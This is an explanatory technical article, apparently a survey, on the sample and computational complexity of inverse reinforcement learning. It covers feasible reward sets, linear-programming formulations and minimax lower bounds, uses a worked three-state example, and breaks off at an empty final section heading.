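# Sample and computational complexity of inverse reinforcement learning

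## The inference problem and what it costs to solve

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of observing an expert's behaviour and inferring a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a designer writes the reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour with a high total score. Ng and Russell gave IRL its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with two uses in mind, which were learning a skill from a demonstrator and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example of a task where people can show what they want far more easily than they can write down how to trade off everything that matters.

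How much data and computing time the inference needs is a more recent question, and the answer depends heavily on what the learner is meant to recover and how it is allowed to collect data.

### A decision process without its reward

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states, A actions and, in the version most IRL theory uses, episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon. In each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, the action and the step number. IRL starts with an MDP without its reward function.

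A small example with three states, two actions and a horizon of two is similar in shape to one in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023). Every episode starts at a fork. Action a leads to the left room with probability 3/4 and to the right room with probability 1/4; action b reverses these probabilities. In either room, the agent chooses a or b again, and the episode ends.

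A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Suppose the expert's policy is to play a everywhere, and suppose for now that the reward is 1 for any action in the left room and 0 otherwise. The value V of a state is the expected total reward from that state on under the policy, so the left room has value 1, the right room 0 and the fork 3/4. The Q-function gives the expected total reward from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. At the fork, Q is 3/4 for a and 1/4 for b. The advantage of an action is its Q minus the value of the state, so b has advantage 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2 at the fork. A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage in any state, so the expert's policy is optimal for this reward.

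### Many rewards, one expert

The expert passes the same test under quite different rewards.

| Reward | What it pays | Q of a at the fork | Q of b at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-room | 1 for any action in the left room | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Habit | 1 for playing a at the fork | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 for any action in the right room, 1/2 for playing a at the fork | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Zero | nothing | 0 | 0 |

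The mixed reward is positive for the room that the expert usually misses, yet the expert's choice is still as good as any other. The zero reward makes every policy optimal. Excluding it with a scaling rule doesn't help much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires non-negative rewards that sum to one, which excludes the zero reward but still allows a reward that is the same everywhere.

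Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that the reward remains unidentifiable even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) likewise say that no number of demonstrations is enough to identify it.

The ambiguity is harmless if the learner only has to act at this fork, but it matters when the environment changes. If the odds are swapped so that a now leads mostly to the right room, the best action becomes b under the left-room reward but is still a under the habit reward. A learner that inferred the habit reward when the left-room reward was true would then collect 1/4 per episode instead of 3/4.

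### The feasible reward set

Much of the recent theory responds by asking for all the candidates at once. The feasible reward set contains every reward, within fixed bounds (usually −1 to 1), under which the expert's policy is optimal. It has an explicit form. A reward r is feasible exactly when there are numbers Vₕ(s), one for each state and step, and non-negative penalties cₕ(s, a) such that

rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)] − cₕ(s, a),

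where s′ is the random next state after action a in state s, the value after the last step is zero, and the penalty is zero for every action that the expert sometimes takes.

The formula follows from the definition of Q as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. If the expert is optimal, Q equals V for the actions it takes and is lower than V by some amount c for the actions it never takes. So Q = V − c, with c = 0 for the actions it takes, and subtracting the expected next value from both sides gives the formula. It recovers the left-room reward when the left room, the right room and the fork have values 1, 0 and 3/4, and playing b at the fork has a penalty of 1/2.

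Metelli and colleagues put a minus sign before the next-state term. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) has a plus there, although the first line of its proof has the minus. The fork example shows the plus can't be right. Take values of 0 for the left room, 1 for the right room and 3/4 for the fork, with no penalties. The minus sign produces the mixed reward, which is feasible. The plus sign produces rewards of 1 for a and 3/2 for b at the fork, so b comes out ahead by 1 and the expert is no longer optimal.

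The formula also shows how little the expert's behaviour constrains the reward. Six reward numbers matter in the example, one for each action at the fork and in each room. The formula expresses them in terms of three values, which can be anything within the bounds, and three penalties, which only have to be non-negative. Complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour therefore gives only three inequalities on six unknowns.

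Papers differ on where the expert must be optimal. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) require the expert to be optimal from every state at every step, including states it never visits, as do Metelli and colleagues. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert achieve the highest possible total value from the start of the episode. If action a always led to the left room, the stricter definition would still rule out some rewards because of what the expert would do in the right room, which it would never enter.

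### Three things to recover

A bound on the sample or computational complexity of IRL means little unless it specifies what the learner must produce, which the literature defines in three different ways.

The oldest target is a single reward. The zero reward is always a candidate, so the learner needs a rule for choosing among rewards. Ng and Russell chose the reward that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from the alternatives, which turns the search into a linear program. Any guarantee for this target also depends on the rule chosen.

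Estimating the whole feasible set postpones that choice. The learner's error is then the distance between the estimated set and the true one. Metelli and colleagues measure it with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

The remaining target is a near-expert policy, one whose value under the unknown true reward is within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but the policy it outputs will still perform almost as well as the expert under that reward.

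Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Even if a learner identifies the fork's feasible set exactly, that set includes the zero reward, under which going right is as good as going left, so the learner needs a selection rule before it has a useful policy. Copying the expert perfectly does not determine what the learner should do once the odds swap.

### Three costs

The data come from demonstrations and interactions. A demonstration is one trajectory of the expert's states and actions, and it usually takes up a person's time. An interaction is one step that the learner itself takes in the environment. Interactions matter because the expert's actions alone don't reveal their purpose. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, someone recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. This person may like carrots, or the treasure may be very hard to reach, and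 only a learner that knows the paths can tell which. At the fork, a learner that sees the expert take action a but doesn't know where a leads can't decide whether a reward for the left room is feasible.

Demonstrations and interactions can partly replace each other. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives separate lower bounds for the two when the target is a near-expert policy. The required number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε², and interaction does not remove this requirement. The required amount of online interaction also grows as 1/ε², and with the number of candidate models of the environment, but it shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate.

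The remaining difficulty is computation. Many IRL algorithms guess a reward, solve the resulting RL problem, compare the solution with the expert and adjust the guess. Solving the RL problem is the inner loop, and it accounts for most of the computation in these methods. In a small environment with known transitions, one solve is fast, because a backward pass from the last step to the first takes about S²AH operations. In a large or unknown environment, each solve is itself a learning problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the computation in any IRL method mainly to these solves, but Ng and Russell's linear program needs no inner loop when the expert's whole policy is known.

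### How the learner may collect data

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) organises the theory of ordinary RL around three ways of getting data, all of which also apply to IRL.

With simulator access (a generative model), the learner can choose any state and action and receive a sampled next state. It doesn't have to reach a state before sampling from it, so the analysis can ignore exploration. In IRL the assumption often covers the expert too. In the setting of Metelli and colleagues, each query also returns an action that the expert would take in the chosen state. This is demanding for a human expert, who would have to say what they would do in situations that never come up.

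With episode access (a forward model), the learner starts at the initial state and has to reach other states by acting. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate how this differs from a simulator with a state that even the best policy reaches with probability one in a million. A simulator can sample from that state in one query, whereas a learner that has to act needs about a million episodes to visit it once. Learning accurate rewards in every state is then infeasible, and Metelli and colleagues suggest weighting errors by how often a policy can visit each state. Little is lost, because a state that policies can rarely reach contributes little to their value.

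Jin and colleagues also introduced reward-free exploration, a task that recurs throughout IRL theory. The learner explores an environment without any reward, well enough to plan for whatever reward is revealed afterwards. This suits IRL because the learner doesn't know the reward while it explores. In the worst case, reward-free exploration takes about S times as many episodes as exploring with a known reward.

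With a fixed dataset, the learner can't collect more data. In the version that Zhao and colleagues study, a behaviour policy, possibly the expert's own, determines which states appear, and the expert supplies the actions. The main difficulty is gaps in coverage. The expert's data at the fork contain no instance of action b, so the learner can't tell where b leads and therefore can't check whether the left-room reward makes action a the better choice.

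### Reading a bound

Any random sample can be unrepresentative, so guarantees for learning from samples have two tolerances. The accuracy ε is the error that the user will accept, and the failure probability δ is the allowed chance of exceeding that error. A method is probably approximately correct (PAC) if its result is within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. Chen and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that meets this guarantee.

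In the fork example, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that log(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples are enough to estimate the probability that action a leads left, with error at most ε and confidence at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 738 samples. Halving ε quadruples the number to 2,952, while making δ a hundred times smaller only raises it to 1,659. Most IRL bounds also scale with 1/ε² and log(1/δ), multiplied by powers of S, A and H.

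Sample complexity also depends on what counts as a sample, which can be a simulator query, a step or an episode. An episode contains H steps, so changing the unit can hide or create a factor of H.

An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm succeeds on every problem in the class with a given number of samples. A minimax lower bound is a number of samples that every algorithm needs on at least one problem in the class. Proofs of lower bounds usually construct problems that look nearly alike but have different answers. Suppose that action b leads left or right with equal probability, that the left room gives a reward of 1, and that action a leads left with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The best action differs between the two cases, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tries, as it does to tell which way a coin is slightly biased. An algorithm that stops much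 earlier gets almost the same data in both cases, so it must often get one of them wrong. The bound describes the worst case, so a particular environment may be much easier.

In order notation, O(f) means at most a constant times f, Ω(f) means at least a constant times f, and Θ(f) means both; a tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. When an upper and a lower bound have the same order, theorists call the algorithm minimax-optimal and regard the problem as settled, at least in the worst case. The omitted constants can still leave a large gap between the bounds. Metelli and colleagues prove matching bounds for estimating the feasible set with a simulator, but the constant is 1/1024 in the lower bound and 8 in the upper, a difference of a factor of about 8,000.

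Some optimal rates also hold only after many episodes. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a well-known RL algorithm whose guarantee matches the lower bound only after about S³AH³ episodes. With S = 100 states, A = 10 actions and a horizon of H = 50, that is more than a trillion episodes.

Some lower bounds apply to only one algorithm. They are weaker than bounds that apply to every algorithm, but readers can easily confuse the two. Chi and colleagues give a clear example from ordinary RL with a simulator, in a setting with no fixed horizon, where a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards and 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. Every algorithm needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples to find a near-optimal policy in this setting. Plain Q-learning, which updates its estimates of Q directly from each sample, can need more.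 On one problem with only four states and two actions, the number of samples it needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which adds a factor of about 100 when γ is 0.99. Other methods avoid this extra factor. Estimating the transition probabilities first and then planning with them achieves the third power, up to logarithms, and so does a modified Q-learning with less noisy updates.

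## Finding one reward when the environment is known

In the easiest version of IRL, the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's complete policy, and must find any one reward under which that policy is optimal. The learner needs no samples, so only computational complexity matters. Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that this problem can be written as a set of linear inequalities, which a linear program solves efficiently.

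### Optimality as linear inequalities

When the policy is fixed, each state's value is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend only on the transitions. Requiring that no action has a positive advantage therefore gives one linear inequality for each alternative to the expert's action in each state.

In the fork example, the expert always plays a. Write r(F, a) for the reward for playing a at the fork, and use L and R for the two rooms. The conditions are

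r(L, a) − r(L, b) ≥ 0

r(R, a) − r(R, b) ≥ 0

r(F, a) − r(F, b) + ½ r(L, a) − ½ r(R, a) ≥ 0

The last line contains halves because choosing a instead of b raises the chance of the left room by 1/2 and lowers the chance of the right room by 1/2. The last line equals 1/2 for the left-room reward, 1 for the habit reward and 0 for the mixed reward.

In general there are SAH unknown rewards and S(A − 1)H inequalities. Linear programming solves the whole problem in time polynomial in both numbers, without an inner loop.

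The sample bounds for this target use a discounted model, in which rewards depend only on the state and a discount factor γ replaces the horizon. If a₁ is the expert's action in every state (relabelling the actions makes this true), the condition is

(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every state s and every other action a. Here R lists the rewards of the S states, Pₐ(s) lists the probabilities of each next state after action a, and P₁ is the full table of these probabilities for a₁. The inverse matrix converts rewards into values by adding up discounted future visits to each state.

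### Why the program needs a margin

The zero reward satisfies all of these inequalities, so a solver could correctly return it. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes how Ng and Russell's program avoids this by maximising the value gap between the expert's action and the best alternative, summed over states. The program also caps the rewards and subtracts a penalty proportional to their total size. If the penalty is too heavy, the zero reward becomes the best solution.

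Komanduru and Honorio put the requirement into the constraints instead. They call a problem β-strictly separable if some reward, with absolute values that sum to one, gives the expert's action an advantage, or gap, of at least β > 0 in every comparison. The zero reward fails because all its gaps are zero. The sum is fixed because doubling the reward would otherwise double every gap. Their program equivalently requires every gap to be at least 1 and minimizes the sum of the reward's absolute values. This is a form of support-vector machine, a method that separates points with a plane and keeps the plane as far from them as possible.

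For the fork, one solution of the program assigns a reward of 1 to a in the left room, −1 to b in the right room and 1/2 to a at the fork. All three gaps equal 1 and the absolute values sum to 2.5, so the largest possible β is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The margin requirement excludes the mixed reward, because the two actions tie at the fork. It also excludes the left-room reward, even if that is the expert's true reward, because both actions give the same reward once the agent is in a room.

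Not every problem has a positive β. Komanduru and Honorio treat the coefficients of each inequality as a point in S-dimensional space, so a reward fits if all the points lie on one side of a plane through the origin. They distinguish three cases. If the origin lies outside the convex hull of the points, some reward makes the expert strictly better everywhere. If it lies on the boundary, every reward that fits has a tie somewhere, and the smallest estimation error can change which case applies, so no finite number of samples is enough. If it lies in the interior, they conclude that only the zero reward fits. This third case can't occur, because a nonzero constant reward always satisfies the inequalities with equality.

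Such ties arise because the rewards depend only on the state. If rewards can also depend on the action, rewarding only the expert's action with 1 in every state makes every gap 1, so β is always at least 1/S. This is the habit reward, which fits any expert and explains very little.

### When the transitions come from samples

Komanduru and Honorio study the case where the learner still has the expert's whole policy but must estimate the transitions. They seek a reward that, with probability at least 1 − δ, makes the policy exactly optimal under the true transitions. To find it, they solve the support-vector program using the estimated transitions.

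To prove that this works, suppose the estimates put every coefficient in the inequalities within η of its true value. By assumption, some reward of total size 1 has true gaps of at least β, so its estimated gaps are at least β − η. Dividing this reward by β − η makes its estimated gaps at least 1, which meets the program's constraints. The program's solution is the smallest reward that meets them, so its size is at most 1/(β − η). Replacing the estimated transitions with the true ones changes each of the solution's gaps by at most η times its size, so its true gaps are at least 1 − η/(β − η), which is nonnegative when η is at most β/2.

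The learner therefore has to estimate the coefficients to within β/2, which takes a number of samples proportional to 1/β². An error in the transitions also affects every later prediction, and the proof bounds the accumulated error by a factor that grows with S. Squaring this factor gives a bound on the order of S² log(SA)/β² samples, which the paper writes as n² log(nk) for n states and k actions.

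The margin can matter more than the number of states. Suppose the fork's rewards depend only on the room, so only the choice at the fork matters. Changing the probabilities from 75% and 25% to 51% and 49% lowers β from 0.5 to 0.02 and makes the bound 625 times larger.

The headline order also leaves out some large factors. With simulator access, the proof's sample count is for each state-action pair, so the total is SA times larger. Without a simulator, the theorem assumes that the learner can reach every state from the starting state in one step with probability at least α, and the bound includes a factor of 1/α. The proof uses the same first action to reach all S states, so α can't exceed 1/S. Either way, the total grows at least as fast as S³ log(SA). The headline order also omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million when γ is 0.99.

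In the conference version, Komanduru and Honorio replace S² with d², where d is the largest number of states that any one action can lead to from a given state. This is a big improvement when d is small. However, a starting state with few successors can't satisfy the assumption that every state can be reached in one step, so the gain requires a simulator or random starting states.

The experiments used 30 random environments at each size, with γ at only 0.1. For seven states, seven actions and β of about 0.0032, the simplified order S² log(SA)/β² gives roughly 19 million samples. The full theorem, with δ = 0.05 and α at its maximum of 1/7, requires about 1.4 billion. The support-vector program reached almost 100% success with slightly more samples than the simplified order gives, while Ng and Russell's program and three other methods did much worse. A run succeeded only if the expert's policy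 was exactly optimal under the recovered reward, which disadvantages methods that aim only for a policy of similar value.

In practice the learner doesn't know β, but it can still check the recovered reward. Komanduru and Honorio suggest multiplying the reward's size by the error bound η. If the product is well below 1, the reward is correct with high probability.

The guarantee covers one reward that fits, which may not resemble the expert's own. A small change in the estimates can also make the program return a very different solution. Estimating the whole feasible set is a separate problem, for which Metelli and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound that grows as S²A.

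### How few samples could be enough

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed for the same task. They construct a family of problems that look nearly alike but have no strictly fitting reward in common.

In every problem, the expert's action leads to each of the S states with equal probability. The other action has slightly unequal probabilities, which differ from problem to problem. The inequalities of each problem confine the reward to a cone with its tip at zero. To keep the cones from overlapping, the construction spreads points over a sphere so that no two are too close (a spherical code) and joins neighbouring points into flat faces. Each face, together with the centre of the sphere, defines one cone, and the other action's probabilities are chosen to produce exactly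 that cone. The cones meet only at their boundaries, so a reward inside one of them is right for that problem and wrong for all the others. A learner that finds such a reward has in effect identified the problem.

Fano's inequality limits how quickly the learner can identify the problem. If one of N problems is picked at random and the data carry at most I units of information about which one, any method of identifying it is wrong with probability at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log N. The main result uses S problems, so the learner needs on the order of log S units of information. Each step of the observed trajectory supplies at most about 3.4/S units, because the two actions behave so similarly. The learner therefore needs on the order of S log S steps, and with noticeably fewer it fails at least half the time.

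The constants in the lower bound are small, so with 1,000 states it guarantees failure only up to about 800 steps, less than one per state. The margin β in this construction also shrinks as the number of states grows, with 1/β² close to 2S³. At that margin, the 2019 upper bound is on the order of S⁵ log S even without its omitted factors, so the two bounds are far apart. For seven states and β = 0.0032, a version of the lower bound that includes β gives about 370 steps, compared with the 19 million above.

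The bound is also limited to problems with two actions and state-only rewards, in which the learner only has to pick out one member of a finite set. It applies only to exact optimality. When S is large, the two actions are so similar that choosing the wrong one loses very little reward, so a learner that needs only a near-expert policy can ignore the difference.

### What makes the computation harder

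Solving a linear program is fast relative to the number of states, but that number can be very large. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe each state, there are more than a billion possible states.

Continuous states make the list of inequalities infinite. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), Ng and Russell dealt with this by sampling some of the inequalities and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) proved a theorem for a similar approach when the state is a single number between −1 and 1. The learner has simulator access and knows the expert's policy. It approximates the transitions with k standard functions, such as sine and cosine waves, and checks the inequalities on a grid, relying on smoothness between grid points. For a fixed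 margin and smoothness, on the order of k² log(k/δ) samples and a linear program with k variables are enough.

With d such numbers, the grid grows exponentially in d. Dexter and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable in general, because d variables with m values each can encode any problem with mᵈ states. To reduce the computation, they assume that the variables split into groups that evolve independently. If each group can be solved separately, adding up the groups' rewards solves the whole problem, and the computation grows exponentially only in the size of the largest group.

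Continuous actions lead to an infinite-dimensional linear program. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) call the exact program computationally intractable, though this is not a hardness theorem. They restrict the unknowns to a finite set of features, sample the constraints at random and accept a small violation ε. The expert's policy is then optimal to within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), which is 101ε when γ is 0.99.

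In a partially observable environment, the expert can't see the full state, so it has to act on its history of actions and observations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and each history adds its own comparisons, so even a known policy can produce an unmanageable number of inequalities. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) reports that Choi and Kim extended Ng and Russell's approach to this setting, but that computational difficulty limited their tests to relatively simple problems. The method in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) handles tens of thousands of states, but its inner loop guarantees only a locally optimal policy.

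If the expert plans imperfectly, seeing it choose a no longer proves that a is at least as good as b, so the inequalities are no longer justified. The learner can instead model the planner and compare simulated plans with the observed behaviour. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that this requires simulating plans for every candidate goal, which is a serious problem when the set of goals is large or infinite. If the learner doesn't know how the expert's planning goes wrong, more computing power won't help, because behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

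In a close relative of IRL, an observer infers several goals at once from noisy actions. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues prove in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of short logical clauses can be satisfied by setting each variable to true or false. Each variable becomes a goal, and each clause becomes an observed action that is possible only if the goals satisfy the clause. Any combination of goals that explains all the actions therefore solves the logic problem. The inference problem is tractable when there are few goals or when one explanation is very probable.

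If P ≠ NP, which is unproven, this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for goal inference, but it does not show that the problem takes exponential time. The sample lower bound of Komanduru and Honorio does not depend on P ≠ NP. It follows from the limited information in the data, so it applies even to a learner with unlimited computing power.

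## Estimating every compatible reward with a simulator

A learner that returns a single reward has chosen one of the possible explanations of the expert's behaviour. Metelli and colleagues studied how many queries a learner needs to estimate the whole feasible reward set, for rewards between −1 and 1. The learner has simulator access to both the environment and the expert. The bounds count its queries, each of which names one state, action and step.

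In the worst case, every algorithm needs on the order of H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² queries. An algorithm that samples every state, action and step equally often matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³ in both results. The main theorems assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so the queries are needed only to learn the transitions.

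### When two reward sets are close

The distance between two rewards is the largest difference between them at any state, action and step. To compare two sets, take each reward in the true set R, find the nearest reward in the estimated set R̂, and record the worst of these distances. Then do the same from R̂ to R. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two results:

D(R, R̂) = max{ sup over r in R of inf over r̂ in R̂ of ‖r − r̂‖, sup over r̂ in R̂ of inf over r in R of ‖r − r̂‖ }

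Both directions are necessary. An estimate containing every bounded reward would have no error in the first direction, because it would include the whole true set, but it would rule out no bounded reward. The zero reward is always feasible, so an estimate containing only that reward would have no error in the second direction. The learner succeeds if D is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

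The zero reward belongs to every feasible set, and every bounded reward is within 1 of it, so D is at most 1. An accuracy of ε = 1 therefore requires no samples, and only much smaller values of ε are of interest.

Metelli and colleagues also show that if D is at most ε, then for every feasible reward the estimated set contains a reward whose optimal policies lose at most 2Hε under the feasible one. With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 4, where total rewards range from −20 to 20. The learner doesn't know which member of the estimated set corresponds to the expert's true reward, so this bound doesn't yet guarantee the performance of any policy it might use.

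### Similar environments have similar feasible sets

The learner estimates the transitions and computes the feasible set as if the estimates were exact. This works only if a small error in the transitions causes a small error in the set, and the central theorem shows that it does.

The fork from the first section shows why. Action a leads left with probability 0.75, and the mixed reward gives 1 in the right room and 0.5 for playing a at the fork, which makes both actions worth 0.75. Suppose the learner estimates that a leads left with probability 0.80. Then a is worth only 0.70, and the mixed reward is no longer feasible. But the learner can put the estimated probabilities into the explicit formula for feasible rewards and keep the same values and penalties. The reward for playing a at the fork becomes 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, which restores the tie. This new reward is feasible in the estimated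 environment and differs from the original by only 0.05.

The same repair works in any environment. It changes each reward by at most the error in the expected next value, and values never exceed the number of remaining steps. The repaired reward can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, and it reaches 9 in one example with ten steps and badly wrong transitions. If η is the largest change the repair makes, dividing every reward by 1 + η brings them all back into range without changing which policies are optimal. The total change is then at most 2η/(1 + η). Swapping the two environments proves the other direction.

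The theorem states that

D(R, R̂) ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = max over s, a, h of (H − h + 1)(m + ‖p − p̂‖₁).

Here ‖p − p̂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities, and m is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever takes action a in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. Since 2ρ/(1 + ρ) is at most 2ρ, the set moves by at most twice the weighted error in the environment, which makes the relationship Lipschitz continuous. The bound is conservative. In the fork example, ρ is 0.2, so the theorem allows a distance of 1/3, although the mixed reward needed a change of only 0.05.

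The term m depends only on which actions the expert takes, not how often. If the expert plays an action one time in a hundred, we learn that the action is as good as the expert's other actions, and we would learn nothing more if the expert played it half the time. A single mistake about m makes ρ at least 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

### Restrictions that break the continuity

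The repair at the fork slightly increased the reward for the expert's action. If rewards can depend only on the state, as Komanduru and Honorio assume, this repair isn't possible and the theorem fails.

Change the fork so that b leads to each room with probability 1/2 and a leads left with probability 1/2 + ε/4. The expert plays a. The reward at the fork is the same for both actions, so it cancels from the comparison. Writing L and R for the rewards of the two rooms, a is at least as good as b when

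(ε/4)(L − R) ≥ 0,

or simply L ≥ R. Now suppose the learner estimates that a leads left with probability 1/2 − ε/4. The two probabilities have each moved by ε/2, a total error of ε. The sign of the comparison flips, and the estimated set requires L ≤ R. The reward with L = 1 and R = −1 is feasible in the true environment. The nearest reward that is feasible in the estimated one has L = R = 0, at a distance of 1. That is the largest distance possible, and it stays the same however small ε is. (The paper's main text prints the second inequality backwards, but its appendix derives it correctly.)

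If rewards could depend on the action, raising the reward for a at the fork by ε/4 and lowering the reward for b by ε/4 would offset the change. The distance for this reward would then be at most ε/4 instead of 1.

Two other common restrictions cause similar jumps. With time-homogeneous rewards, which must be the same at every step, a shift of ε in the transitions can move the set by at least 1/4. A bonus that makes the expert's choice optimal at one step also applies at later steps, where it can make a different choice by the expert suboptimal. With margin rewards, every action the expert avoids must be worse than the expert's by at least a fixed amount. In the appendix's calculation, a reward can just achieve the required margin in the true environment, but no reward can under an estimate that makes the two actions' odds equal, so the estimated set is empty.

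Metelli and colleagues argue that a learner can't efficiently recover these restricted sets by estimating the transitions. They add that state-only rewards may still be learnable under another formulation of the problem. Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee for a single reward is one example. But in the altered fork, their margin β is proportional to ε, so their bound of order 1/β² also grows without limit as the two actions become alike.

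### One unusual action hidden among many

The lower bound comes from two families of problems. The simpler one produces the log(1/δ) term.

An episode starts in a waiting state, leaves it at a random step, and moves to one of about S states with equal probability. The next action leads to a plus state or a minus state, where the episode stays until the end. The expert always plays the same action, a₀. In one version of the problem, every action reaches the plus state with probability 1/2. In each of about SAH other versions, the only difference is that one action a*, in one state and at one step, reaches the plus state with probability 1/2 + ε′.

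To see how the exception affects the feasible set, suppose K steps are left and the reward is −1 per step in the plus state and +1 in the minus state. The unusual action then loses 2ε′K in future reward compared with a₀, so a₀ is still optimal if the unusual action's immediate reward is 2ε′K higher. Without the exception, this reward would make a₀ suboptimal. The nearest reward that is feasible without the exception lowers the unusual action's immediate reward by ε′K and raises that of a₀ by ε′K.

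The two feasible sets are thus at least ε′K apart. If this distance is 2ε, no estimate can be closer than ε to both, so a learner accurate to within ε must determine whether the exception is there. Because the bias builds up over K steps, an ε′ on the order of ε/H is enough to produce this distance.

Detecting the exception is like detecting a slightly biased coin. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits how well any test can tell two situations apart when they produce similar data. If the learner takes n samples at the place in question, its chance of error is at least ¼exp(−8nε′²). Keeping this below δ requires

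n ≥ log(1/(4δ))/(8ε′²),

which is on the order of H² log(1/δ)/ε². The learner has to check about SAH places, and the total is on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε². Two of the three powers of H come from the way a small bias accumulates over the rest of the episode. The third comes from the number of steps at which the exception could occur. It disappears when the transitions are the same at every step, because samples from different steps then count towards the same estimate.

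### A pattern in the transitions

The extra factor of S comes from problems in which each action has an unknown pattern of transition probabilities over about S/2 possible next states. The expert's action a₀ leads to each of these states with equal probability. Every other action multiplies the probabilities of half of them by 1 + ε′ and those of the other half by 1 − ε′. This split can differ for each action, state and step.

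The number of possible patterns is exponential in S. Metelli and colleagues use a result from coding theory to select at least 2^(m/5) of them, where m is the number of rooms, so that any two differ in a fixed fraction of the rooms.

For any pattern, some reward distinguishes it from the others. This reward is −1 per step in each room the pattern makes more likely and +1 per step in each room it makes less likely. An action with exactly this pattern earns ε′K less future reward than a₀, so its immediate reward can be ε′K higher than a₀'s without making it the better choice. An action with a different pattern loses less future reward, so it would be better than a₀ under the same reward. The feasible sets for two patterns are therefore at least a fixed fraction of ε′K apart, and an accurate learner has to identify the right pattern.

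Fano's inequality, which Komanduru and Honorio also used in their lower bound for finding a single reward, converts this into a number of samples. Identifying one of 2^(m/5) patterns takes information proportional to S, and each sampled next state provides at most 2ε′² units of information, so the learner needs on the order of S/ε′², or SH²/ε², samples for each state, action and step. Multiplying by the SAH combinations of state, action and step gives a total on the order of H³S²A/ε².

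The extra factor of S comes from having to cover every reward. To evaluate an action under one fixed reward, the learner needs only the average value of the next state, which is a single number however many states there are. But the feasible set contains rewards that favour every combination of rooms, so the learner needs the full distribution over next states. Reward-free exploration has an extra factor of S for the same reason.

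### Learning which actions the expert takes

If the expert is deterministic, the learner can recover its whole policy with SH queries, one for each state and step. An expert that chooses randomly among several optimal actions is harder to observe, because the learner may miss an action that the expert rarely takes.

Missing an action that the expert sometimes plays is a serious error. Suppose the expert seems always to play a₀ but sometimes plays another action with the same consequences. If it never played the other action, a reward of 1 for a₀ and −1 for the other would be feasible. Because it plays both, a feasible reward must give both actions the same value, and the nearest such reward is at a distance of 1 from the first.

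Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that any action the expert ever takes has at least a known probability π_min. They prove that the learner then needs at least SH log(1/δ)/(8 log(1/(1 − π_min))) queries, even if it knows the transitions. With 10 states, 20 steps and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,100 queries when π_min is 0.1 and about 115,000 when it is 0.001. The bound doesn't depend on ε, because the learner either knows that the expert takes an action or doesn't. It grows without limit as π_min approaches zero, so some such assumption is necessary.

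### Why sampling everything equally is enough

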